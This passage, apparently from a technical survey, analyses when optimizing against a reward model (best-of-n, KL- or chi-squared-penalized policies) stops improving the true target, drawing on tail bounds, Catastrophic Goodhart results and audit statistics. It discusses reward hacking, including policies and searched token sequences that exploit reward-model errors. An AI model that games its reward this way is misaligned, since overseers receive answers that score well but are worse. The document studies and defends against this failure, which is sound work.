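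This bound doesn't grow with n, while the shortfall of plain best-of-n grows like (1 − r)·√(2 log n). With r = 0.9 and one irrelevant feature, the pessimistic bound is 0.39 standard deviations, and plain best-of-n falls short by that much only beyond 10,000 draws. But the pessimistic method already does better at 1,000 draws, where its shortfall is below 0.21, compared with 0.32 for plain best-of-n.

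The method trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and uses the prediction error as the penalty. This is meant to measure the irrelevant part without requiring anyone to identify the relevant features. The proof assumes that the training answers never vary in the irrelevant directions, although the candidate answers do. In the experiments, the same language model wrote both. In the linear model, a network trained to convergence on answers that vary in the irrelevant directions would learn those directions too, and the penalty would vanish. The practical method therefore depends on the network learning common patterns better than rare ones, which the theorem doesn't cover.

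The penalty still worked well in the tests. On the grade-school math problems, accuracy with the penalty peaked at 83% and was still 81% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder and mostly non-mathematical tasks, accuracy with plain best-of-n fell from 17% to 2%. With the penalty added, it fell only to 11%, but the penalty alone, with no reward model, scored 22%. The penalty alone also did best on competition math. These results don't fit the theoretical model, in which the proxy is right about everything relevant and dropping it would leave nothing to select on. In the examples Yu and colleagues examined, the penalty favored answers in the required format, which may account for much of the improvement.

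### What evidence could support each assumption

The company would need evidence about the answers it selects, but ordinary data contains few of them. With best-of-1,000, half of selected answers come from the top 0.07% by score. Among 1,000 ordinary answers that people have rated, fewer than one on average is in that group. A straight line fitted to those ratings can't show whether the curve continues, bends or drops at such high scores.

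Ratings of the answers that best-of-1,000 selects would fill this gap, but they would also measure its gain directly, without any assumption. Assuming linear or increasing dependence would then matter only for larger numbers of draws, such as 10,000. Increasing dependence is easier to defend there because it doesn't specify the size of the improvement or depend on the rating scale.

Breeders have a reason to expect the relationship between a trait and its inherited part to stay linear beyond their data. If many genes each have a small effect on the trait, the two are close to jointly normal. Breeders also weigh every new generation, so they soon notice if the relationship stops being linear. Nothing comparable is known about reward models, and the falling curves are evidence against both linearity and joint normality.

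The feature assumption needs a different kind of evidence. The company can measure how far the feature averages have moved under the optimized policy without asking anyone for a rating. But it can't tell from the features whether one is missing, so it also needs people who know the task. Traffic engineers could probably draw up a decent list of features. For the glucose simulator, which offers many health indicators, Liu, Sun and Zheng judged that they couldn't choose the right ones without medical expertise. For a chatbot's answers, where the target is whatever a careful reader would value, it is hard to see who could list the features.

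## What does knowledge of the tails add?

A company may not know how the average rating depends on the score but still know something about its reward model's errors. For example, it might know that large overestimates are no more common than large underestimates, or that errors beyond a certain size almost never occur. Under strong selection, knowing how quickly large errors become rare matters far more than knowing the shape of the errors, such as whether they are symmetric. The shape changes the possible loss only by a constant factor, whereas the rate at which large errors become rare affects how fast the loss grows with selection.

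### Symmetry and a single peak

The target is again V = rU + e, where the residual e has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.436 for r = 0.9. If the company keeps the top fraction q of answers by score, the target gains r·z plus the average of e over those answers. That average can't be lower than the average of the lowest fraction q of all residuals. Risk managers use the same quantity for portfolios and call it expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. They have worked out how large it can be when only the mean and variance of the losses are known.

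For a standard deviation of 1, the answer is √((1 − q)/q), which the two-point distribution from Cantelli's inequality attains. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) calls such two-point worst cases pathological and excludes them by assuming symmetry or a single peak.

If the residual is symmetric, a tail of probability q that averages −T comes with an equal tail on the other side that averages T. Together they contribute at least 2qT² to the variance, so T is at most 1/√(2q). Because underrated answers must account for as much of the variance as overrated ones, the largest possible loss is about √½, or 0.71, times what it would be without symmetry. Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024) derive the same limit for the cutoff at which the tail begins, along with the three-valued distribution that attains it, in *Extremal cases of distortion risk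 measures with partial information*.

If the residuals have a single peak, they become steadily rarer on both sides of the most common value. This rules out a separate cluster of terrible answers but allows a long flat tail, which is nearly as bad. In the worst case, most answers share one residual, and a fraction 1.5q of them is spread evenly below it. The selected answers are then the worst two-thirds of that stretch, and their average residual is −√(8/(9q) − 1). For small q, assuming a single peak therefore reduces the largest possible loss by only about 6%. *Range Value-at-Risk bounds for unimodal distributions under partial information* (Bernard, Kazzi and Vanduffel, 2020) derives bounds on tail averages under this assumption. *Analyzing distortion riskmetrics and weighted entropy for unimodal and symmetric distributions* (2025) covers a wider class of risk measures under symmetry, a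 single peak or both.

The table shows the largest possible loss relative to r·z, in standard deviations of the target, for r = 0.9.

| Known about the residual | Factor for small q | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 1 | 4.3 | 43.6 |
| Single peak | 0.94 | 4.1 | 41.1 |
| Symmetric | 0.71 | 3.1 | 30.8 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.67 | 2.9 | 29.1 |

In every row, selecting a fraction one hundred times smaller makes the loss ten times larger, because the loss still grows as 1/√q. For a normal proxy, r·z is 2.4 for the top 1% and 3.6 for the top 0.01%, so only the first column comes near a guarantee. Symmetry lowers the smallest top fraction with a guaranteed improvement from 3.9% to about 2.0%. The symmetry assumption is also hard to defend for a reward model, because it would mean that for every answer the model overrates for convincing but invented citations,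 there is another it underrates by the same amount.

*Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints* (Liu, Zhang and Zuo, 2026) also requires the unknown distribution to be close to a reference distribution, such as a normal one. It measures closeness by the root mean square gap between the two distributions' quantiles. If this gap is δ, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the tail average is at most δ/√q worse than the reference distribution's. A small δ keeps the loss small for moderate selection, but the bound still grows as 1/√q as q shrinks.

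### Bounded higher moments

The rate improves if the company can limit a higher moment than the second. Suppose the average of |e|ᵖ is at most Kᵖ for some p above 2. Under best-of-n no answer's weight exceeds n, so among selected answers the average of |e|ᵖ is at most n·Kᵖ. The average of |e| can't exceed the p-th root of that, and therefore

loss ≤ K·n^(1/p).

The loss is of the familiar order √n when p = 2 and of order n^(1/4) when p = 4. For top-fraction selection, 1/q replaces n. The rate can't be improved without further assumptions, because for each n the residual could be about −K·n^(1/p) on the top 1/n of answers.

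If the residual's fourth moment is no larger than that of a normal distribution with the same variance, K is 0.574 for r = 0.9. With a normal proxy, improvement is then guaranteed for up to about 500 draws, compared with 57 when only the correlation is known. This assumption excludes rare disasters. In the five-answer example, answer E has a residual of −4.15 and alone contributes 0.01 × 4.15⁴ = 2.97 to the fourth moment. A normal residual with the same variance would have a fourth moment of only 0.10.

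No matter how many moments the company can limit, the possible loss still grows as a power of n, while r·z for a normal proxy grows only like √(2 log n). So the guarantee always runs out at some number of draws.

### Residuals with normal-like tails

To keep the guarantee at any number of draws, the company needs a limit on all moments at once. A residual is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter s² if, for every number t,

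avg[exp(t·e)] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

A normal residual with variance s² satisfies this with equality. The variance parameter is always at least as large as the variance, and for some distributions it is much larger.

Take any policy with weights w. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, which gives

log avg[exp(−t·e)] ≥ −t·avg[w·e] − KL.

The left side is at most t²s²/2. Writing the loss as −avg[w·e] and dividing by t gives

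loss ≤ KL/t + t·s²/2.

The best choice is t = √(2·KL)/s, and the loss is then at most s·√(2·KL). Mroueh's limit on the proxy gain is the same inequality applied to the proxy instead of the residual. If s² equals the residual's variance, 1 − r², the target gain satisfies

g ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(2·KL).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With a normal proxy, both terms of the bound now grow like √(2 log n), the first multiplied by r and the second by √(1 − r²). The bound therefore guarantees improvement for all large n if r exceeds √(1 − r²), which means a correlation above about 0.71 (r² > 1/2). At or below that correlation the bound is never positive, because the gain in a normal proxy can't exceed √(2·KL).

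The table compares the guaranteed gains for r = 0.9 and a normal proxy.

| Draws n | Variance only | Fourth moment as for a normal residual | Sub-Gaussian, s² = 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.60 | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | −27.3 | −2.3 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | −304 | −13.8 | 2.17 |

An example shows that the threshold of 1/2 for r² can't be lowered. Let the proxy U be standard normal and write s for √(1 − r²). Set the residual to s·U when U is between −1.54 and 1.54, and to −s·U otherwise. The residual is exactly normal with variance 1 − r², since reversing these signs doesn't change a symmetric distribution. It is also uncorrelated with the proxy, because the two regions contribute equally to the variance of U. Above a score of 1.54, the target is (r − s)·U. For r = 0.9 that is 0.464·U, and best-of-10,000 gains 1.79, barely more than the guaranteed 1.70. For r = 0.6 the target is −0.2·U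 at high scores, so it falls without limit as n grows. Strong selection at a correlation of 0.6 is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, even when the proxy and residual are both normal and uncorrelated with each other.

The assumption implies that the target can rise indefinitely, which makes it stronger than it looks. If ratings have a maximum and scores are normal, then beyond some score rU exceeds the maximum rating, and the residual falls as the score rises. The variance parameter is then at least r², and the bound is again never positive. On a real rating scale, the assumption is at best a good approximation for selection that stays well below the top of the scale.

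Tails between normal and heavy give intermediate rates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies quantities whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, where θ is 2 for sub-Gaussian tails, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy tails. It proves that best-of-n can shift the average of such a quantity by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ). The theorem is about rewards, but the argument covers any quantity with these tails, including the residual. If the residual has exponential tails, which can count as light, the loss may therefore grow like log n and eventually overtake the √(2 log n) gain of a normal proxy.

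### Why a chi-squared limit works where a KL limit fails

The sub-Gaussian bound uses the KL divergence, while every guarantee from the correlation alone uses the chi-squared divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why limiting the KL divergence isn't enough without knowledge of the tails. If a quantity has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, some policy can raise its average by any desired amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. The paper also extends this result to language models that write their answers word by word.

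The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high value t to k/t, which raises the average by at least about k. The KL divergence is roughly (k/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose a reward model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ on ordinary answers, for any t above 1. A policy that behaves normally except that one answer in a thousand scores above 10,000 raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.02 nats, about a tenth of the divergence for best-of-2. But only one in a trillion ordinary answers scores that high, so the chi-squared divergence is about a million, the same as for best-of-n with about two million draws.

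A policy can't keep the chi-squared divergence small in this way, because it can move an average by at most c standard deviations, where c is the square root of that divergence. Raising an average by 1 therefore takes a chi-squared divergence of at least one over the variance, however extreme the outcomes are. A correlation requires finite variances but gives no information about tails, so the chi-squared divergence is the right measure for a company that knows only the correlation.

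Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the target is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence leaves the average target almost unchanged. They call the combination of an enormous proxy value and no improvement in the target "catastrophic Goodhart". But their first theorem also applies to a target with a heavy lower tail, which a policy can lower as far as one likes with almost no KL divergence.

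Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find such policies. When the objective is the average score minus a KL penalty, they expect both terms to grow during optimization, which might still improve the target. They think the danger is greater when designers cap the KL divergence instead. Once a policy's average score is very high, the score can rise further at the same divergence if the policy's hacks become more extreme and its other answers get worse.

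Designers can avoid the problem by clipping the scores so that the proxy is bounded. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, researchers often clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But clipping causes other problems where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading agent's profits and losses are clipped, for example, a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a smaller loss that reaches the limit.

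Zhang and colleagues instead limit a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that penalize large weights more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared divergence), so limiting one limits the other. The best policy under that limit has weights that rise linearly above a cutoff, as in InferenceTimePessimism. Zhang and colleagues prove that any Rényi limit of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for all θ, even with heavy tails. In training experiments, some with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and others with token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme scores better than KL did and kept the proxy closer to a gold reward.

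They also describe a simple selection rule that picks the best of n draws with probability k/log n and otherwise picks a draw at random. The KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded as n grows, so it does not reveal that the average of the picked draw can keep growing. With θ = 1/2, the largest of n draws grows like (log n)², so the average of the picked draw grows like log n.

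If the company knows that the residual is sub-Gaussian, a chi-squared limit is needlessly strict. At r = 0.9, the company would have to stop at 57 draws, even though the target is certain to improve at a million draws.

### Errors that are independent of the target

Much of the work on tails models a proxy as the target plus an error, U = V + X, and assumes the error is independent of the target. In this setup the proxy isn't standardized. A very large X produces a very negative residual, because rU is high while V is ordinary.

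If the error is independent of the target and the company keeps all answers above a cutoff t, the selected answers are at least as good on average as ordinary ones. For any fixed error x, the condition U ≥ t means V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average target. The tails determine how much better the selected answers are.

Kwa and colleagues prove two opposite limits as the cutoff rises:

- If the error's upper tail is slightly more than heavy (the technical condition is "subexponential") and sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target returns to its original level.
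- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without limit.

When the sum of two normal variables is very high, the most likely reason is that both are fairly high. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately high ones. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme value is almost always the error.

They prove a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty of strength β. The optimal weights are proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β)·exp(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of the target, and the policy reweights the target exactly as if the proxy had no error. As β shrinks, the average of an unbounded target rises without limit. The argument requires both factors to have finite averages, which they do if the tails of X and V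 are thinner than any exponential.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume independence in most of their results, but they study the correlation between proxy and target among only the selected outcomes. They do this because a proxy that no longer correlates with the target among those outcomes can't guide stricter selection.

| Target | Error | Correlation among selected outcomes | Average target as selection tightens |
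|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Reaches zero | Levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Falls very slowly toward zero | Keeps rising |
| Uniform | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to its original level |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches one | Keeps rising |

In the third row, a high overall correlation does not prevent the average target from falling. In one of their examples, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the target's, so the overall correlation is greater than 0.99999, yet the average target still peaks and then drops sharply. An outcome with a low target needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and in a power-law tail, the larger the error must be, the further it tends to exceed that requirement. Selected outcomes with lower targets therefore tend to have higher proxies.

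El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of outcomes. This is about 48% for r = 0.9 and 14% for r = 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are much stricter than the 3.9% and 0.2% derived earlier from the correlation alone. They mark where further selection might stop helping, whereas the earlier limits mark where selected answers might be worse than ordinary ones. If the error is independent, the target's average stays at or above its original value even beyond the stricter limits.

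### Errors that depend on the target

If the error can depend on the target, knowing that it is small and averages zero isn't enough to guarantee that optimizing the proxy helps. In their last theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that at every value of the target, the error averages zero and has the same variance ε², which can be arbitrarily small. This is a much stronger assumption than a correlation, but they still construct a case in which the average target falls without limit as selection tightens.

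In their example, the target is never positive, and very negative values are exponentially rare. The error has a power-law upper tail at every target value, but the tail is slightly thicker where the target is worse. The density of large errors falls like x⁻⁵ at a target of 0 and approaches x⁻⁴ as the target goes to minus infinity. Raising the cutoff favors outcomes with thicker error tails, which here are the worse ones. A rough calculation suggests that the average target above the cutoff falls slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the cutoff.

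A proxy is an unbiased measurement of the target if its error averages zero at every target value. Selection by score depends on the target's average rising with the proxy, and the example also shows that unbiased measurement doesn't guarantee this.

Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails. The target is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extremely high proxy values then come almost entirely from targets between −1 and 1, because only those have errors. As the proxy increases, the average target approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favors targets near 1 within that range.) If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the average target would rise without limit, so making the proxy exact for the best outcomes makes strong selection less useful.

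In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider two cases where target and error need not be independent. In the first, target and error are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance. The target still rises in proportion to the cutoff, as in the linear case, with a slope that depends on the covariance of target and error. This holds whenever proxy and target correlate positively. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign because the target keeps improving even as the correlation between proxy and target among selected outcomes goes to zero.

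The second case has an exponentially distributed target with mean 1 and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the target is near zero, its lowest value. If the error's density falls like x⁻ᵇ and its smallest value is η, the average target when the proxy exceeds a high cutoff m is close to (η/m)^(b−1). A larger b makes the error's tail lighter, but the average target falls faster as m rises, because in this construction a large error then requires a target even closer to zero.

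The average target may collapse only under very strong selection. With b = 4 and η = 0.1, the correlation is above 0.99. Keeping the top 1 in 20,000 outcomes raises the average target from 1 to about 11, because outcomes with a high target are still more common in that group than extreme errors. Keeping the top 1 in 27 million lowers it to almost zero. A company could therefore test selection at 20,000 draws, get excellent results and have no sign that stronger selection would fail. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that because nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance, developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems.

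### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, a more realistic reference policy, looked normal and showed no sign of a heavy tail.

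Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but an average score only 0.026 higher. Keeping the highest-scoring ordinary texts would raise the score far more at the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare ones with much higher scores.

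A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, though it doesn't prove it. If the error were also independent of the target, stronger selection would keep raising the target. In the gold-model experiments, however, true scores peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues consider dependence the likely explanation, meaning that the features of an answer that inflate its score also make it worse. The reward models in those experiments may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

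### Right answers against wrong ones

For problems with a checkable answer, the target has two values, right and wrong, and the scores have one distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

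Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. With few draws the means decide the contest, and with many draws the standard deviations do. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The wrong answers catch up when μ₁ + σ₁·√(2 log n) = μ₂ + σ₂·√(2 log n), which gives a turnover at about

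n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

Both distributions here have the lightest tails considered so far, and strong selection still fails. If right answers instead have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy may fall at first and later approach 100%. Hsu and colleagues recommended caution when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy overall tail does no harm if it comes from the right answers.

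The turnover is extremely sensitive to the spread of scores. Suppose right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean one point above that of wrong answers. The turnover comes at about 260 draws if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. When half of all answers are right, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.40 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so it barely changes while the safe number of draws grows about a thousandfold.

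Even when the probability of picking a right answer approaches 1 as the number of draws n grows, it does so more slowly than the probability that the draws include a right answer. The probability of including one approaches 1 exponentially fast, while with normal scores the probability of picking one approaches 1 only like a power of n.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from two sets of mathematics problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, a combination that leads to a turnover.

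They turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no ratings. As answers arrive, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. If the other distribution is wider, the rule computes n* and stops once the number of draws exceeds it, but never before 32 draws. On the datasets where best-of-n eventually got worse, the rule gave higher accuracy with far fewer draws. On the others, it did not improve accuracy. The rule works only if the reward model gives right answers higher scores on average, and it extrapolates from the bulk of the scores to extremes that few draws have reached.

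## Can the agreement be measured well enough to rely on?

Every guarantee so far assumes the correlation is known. The company has only an estimate from answers people have rated. That estimate may describe the wrong set of answers or miss rare answers that matter a lot under strong selection.

### The correlation within each question

Suppose a model gives three equally likely answers to each of two questions.

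| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | score 8, rating 10 | score 9, rating 9 | score 10, rating 8 |
| Hard | score 1, rating 3 | score 2, rating 2 | score 3, rating 1 |

Across all six answers, score and rating have a correlation of 0.90, because answers to the easy question have both higher scores and higher ratings than answers to the hard one. Within each question, the correlation is −1. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same question, so only the correlation within questions affects which answer it picks. With many draws, it almost always returns the worst answer to each question, and the average rating falls from 5.5 to 4.5.

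The bound still holds with a pooled correlation if the company also measures the proxy gain in pooled standard deviations. Always picking the top score gives z = 0.28 and c = 1.41, so the bound allows a fall of up to 0.36, and the actual fall is 0.28. The bound can fail if the company combines a pooled correlation with a proxy gain measured within questions. That gain is z = 1.22, for which the formula gives an improvement of at least 0.79 standard deviations, but the target actually falls by 1.22. A company makes this mistake if it looks up the limit of 57 draws for a pooled correlation of 0.9, because that limit assumes scores standardized within each question.

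To measure the right correlation, the company needs ratings for at least two answers to each question. With exactly two, it can correlate the difference in score with the difference in rating.

The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on programs by several language models. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, the top eighth by score were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 13 points less often. A company that replaces its language model therefore needs a new measurement, even if it keeps the reward model.

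### Agents that act over many steps

For an agent, the company has to use occupancy measures, the shares of time a policy spends in each state and action, to calculate both the correlation and the divergence.

Checking whether two policies choose similar actions in each state is easier, but it isn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from their insulin-dosing simulator, where the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. The optimized policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two look almost the same at any single step. Over time the small differences accumulate, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. When they trained policies with a chi-squared penalty on action probabilities, even the best penalty strength produced a policy that scored slightly lower on the target than the reference policy.

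Their proof that no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement used an environment with a good state that the proxy undervalues and a bad state that it overvalues. With r = 0.9, the reference policy spends 2.5% of its time in each, and the proxy and target agree the rest of the time. Raising the probability of leaving the good state from 1% to 2% per step reduces the time spent there to 1.7%. The KL divergence between action probabilities, averaged over the run, is 0.00007 nats. The KL divergence between the shares of time spent in each state is 0.0028 nats, about forty times as much. With rarer departures and a longer horizon, the divergence between action probabilities can be made arbitrarily small, but doubling the departure rate still lowers the target by about 0.017 standard deviations.

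The angle-sum bound gives the right answer here if we calculate it from the shares of time. The proxy gain is z = 0.017 and c is 0.074, so the lower bound on the target's change is −0.017, and the target falls by exactly 0.017. The fall is small because the policy can affect only 5% of its time, whereas the insulin policy affects the patient's glucose throughout the run.

A chatbot also acts in steps, since it writes one token at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between action probabilities matches the KL divergence between occupancy measures here, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This fails when a model uses tools or talks with users, whose replies it doesn't control. Even for plain text, small differences per token can compound into a large chi-squared divergence for the whole answer. If each of 200 tokens independently has a chi-squared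 divergence of 0.01, the answer has a divergence of 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 6.3.

### What an audit can miss

Suppose the company has people rate N randomly chosen ordinary answers. If some kind of answer has probability p, the audit misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 500, this is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61.

There is therefore a 61% chance that the audit contains no such answer. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to rate about 3,000 answers (roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction of answers that are of this kind).

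Best-of-n searches through answers in the same way. An audit of 500 answers has a 39% chance of including one of the rare kind, so most such audits would contain none. A batch of 500 draws has the same 39% chance of including one, and if the reward model scores that kind very highly, best-of-500 returns it almost every time it appears. In the earlier example with a bad region of probability 0.001, where the proxy is 4 and the target is −10, best-of-500 lowers the average target by about two standard deviations.

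An audit of N answers therefore says little about selection much stronger than best-of-N. Gui and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Take two cases in which the average target depends on the proxy's rank in the same way, except in the top fraction δ. Their best-of-n results then differ by at most the range of the target times

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

For δ = 0.001, this limit is 1% of the range at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000. The limit is sharp, so a fault in the top 0.1% of scores can be almost undetectable with ten draws and determine most selections with a thousand. A best-of-n curve that rises across a whole pool of rated answers could still fall at larger n, however large the pool is.

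The company can do better than a random audit because scores cost far less than ratings. It could generate and score 100,000 ordinary answers and have people rate only the 100 with the highest scores. In the example, nearly all of those 100 would come from the bad region, so people would find the fault using a fifth as many ratings as the random audit. To estimate the correlation as well, the company would need people to rate a random sample of the remaining answers, and it would have to weight each group by its share of ordinary answers.

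For best-of-n, people can measure the agreement by rating the highest-scoring ordinary answers, because those are the answers best-of-n returns. This works less well for a trained policy, which may write answers that are more polished but worse than ordinary answers with the same score. For such a policy, people have to rate its own answers.

### How precise is a sample correlation?

If scores and ratings are jointly normal, statisticians can put a confidence interval around a sample correlation. Suppose the company rates two answers to each of 250 questions and finds a correlation of 0.90 between the differences in score and the differences in rating. The 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.92. For a normal proxy, the largest number of draws with a guaranteed improvement is between 41 and 78, so a careful company would treat 41 as the limit.

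This interval can be badly wrong when rare answers contribute much of the variance. In the bad-region example, proxy and target are equal outside the region, and the true correlation is 0.91. The table shows what random audits of 500 answers would find.

| Answers from the bad region in the audit | Probability | Sample correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.00 |
| One | 30% | about 0.83 |
| Two or more | 9% | about 0.69 or lower |

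Hardly any audit gives a correlation close to 0.91, and most give a perfect one. Resampling the rated answers, a common way to get a confidence interval without assuming normality, doesn't help. If the audit contains no bad answers, neither does any resample, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

Larger samples eventually solve this problem, but slowly if the tails are heavy. The sampling error of a variance or covariance depends on fourth moments, which can be infinite even when the correlation exists. If the probability that a target exceeds x falls like 1/x³, the largest of N values is around N^(1/3), and its square is around N^(2/3). That single value contributes around N^(−1/3) to the average square, and the error in the estimated variance shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error takes eight times as many samples, compared with four times when fourth moments are finite.

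A rating scale with fixed ends has finite moments, but a target such as commute time or trading profit may have no limit. Without a limit, no finite audit can guarantee that the correlation is positive. A one-in-a-billion outcome could have a target value extreme enough to make the correlation negative, and the audit would almost certainly miss it.

The ratings also contain errors. If different raters make independent random errors, the measured correlation is lower than the true one, and the company is more cautious than it needs to be. Errors that raters share with the reward model are more dangerous. If both score answers too highly for a confident tone, the measured correlation is too high, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't correct it. The company should also exclude from the measurement any ratings it used to train the reward model, since the model will usually fit those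 better than new ones.

### Estimating the weights

Computing the bound also requires c, which depends on the weights w. For best-of-n, a formula gives c. For a trained language model, the weights come from the models' probabilities. In tasks with many steps, ORPO and Max-Min have to estimate the weights with a discriminator.

The fourth-root rate that Liu, Sun and Zheng proved for these estimates is slow, and it covers only the average absolute error in w.

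A small average error in w doesn't imply a small error in c, because c depends on the squares of the weights. In the earlier example, the optimized policy produces an outcome 1% of the time and the reference policy produces it once in a million, which adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. If the discriminator gives that outcome a weight of 1 instead of 10,000, the average absolute error under the reference is only about 0.01, but almost all of that 100 is missing from the estimate.

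The experiments leave some doubt about whether discriminators detect such outcomes. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, Liu, Sun and Zheng found no behavior that the discriminator classed as impossible under the reference policy. They caution that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to recognize rare events, and they consider reliable methods for such cases an open problem. An estimated c is therefore most likely to be too small when the policy does something that the reference policy almost never does.

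### Accuracy among the best answers

Two studies measured agreement among the answers that optimization favors. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a model in which the proxy is a function of the target and both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They measure the win rate, against ordinary answers, of the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. In this model, the KL divergence depends only on the strength of the penalty, not on where the proxy makes its errors.

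Their formula lets us compare two proxies with the same correlation. Suppose one proxy reverses the order of the better half of answers and the other reverses the worse half. Both have a correlation of 0.75 with the target. At a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, the proxy that reverses the worse half achieves a win rate of 90%, the same as a perfect proxy, while the one that reverses the better half achieves only 60%. As optimization continues, their win rates approach 100% and 50%, respectively, the latter being no better than ordinary answers.

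To test this idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics as proxies. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model checked which ones an answer met. GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of answers and refined the rubric to distinguish between them. Some pairs came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, some from a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some from a mixture of strong models.

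On 1,000 prompts, they measured how often each rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1, which also served as the judge. The ordinary answers came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they later trained, and the high-quality answers from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of it. The last column shows how often a model trained on medical questions with the rubric beat Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Agreement, ordinary answers | Agreement, high-quality answers | Win rate after training |
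|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

A test on ordinary answers would have missed most of the difference between these rubrics. Refining them with one great pair barely changed agreement on ordinary answers but raised it by more than five points on high-quality ones, and the trained model improved too. With longer training, models using the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those using the most refined rubrics declined much later.

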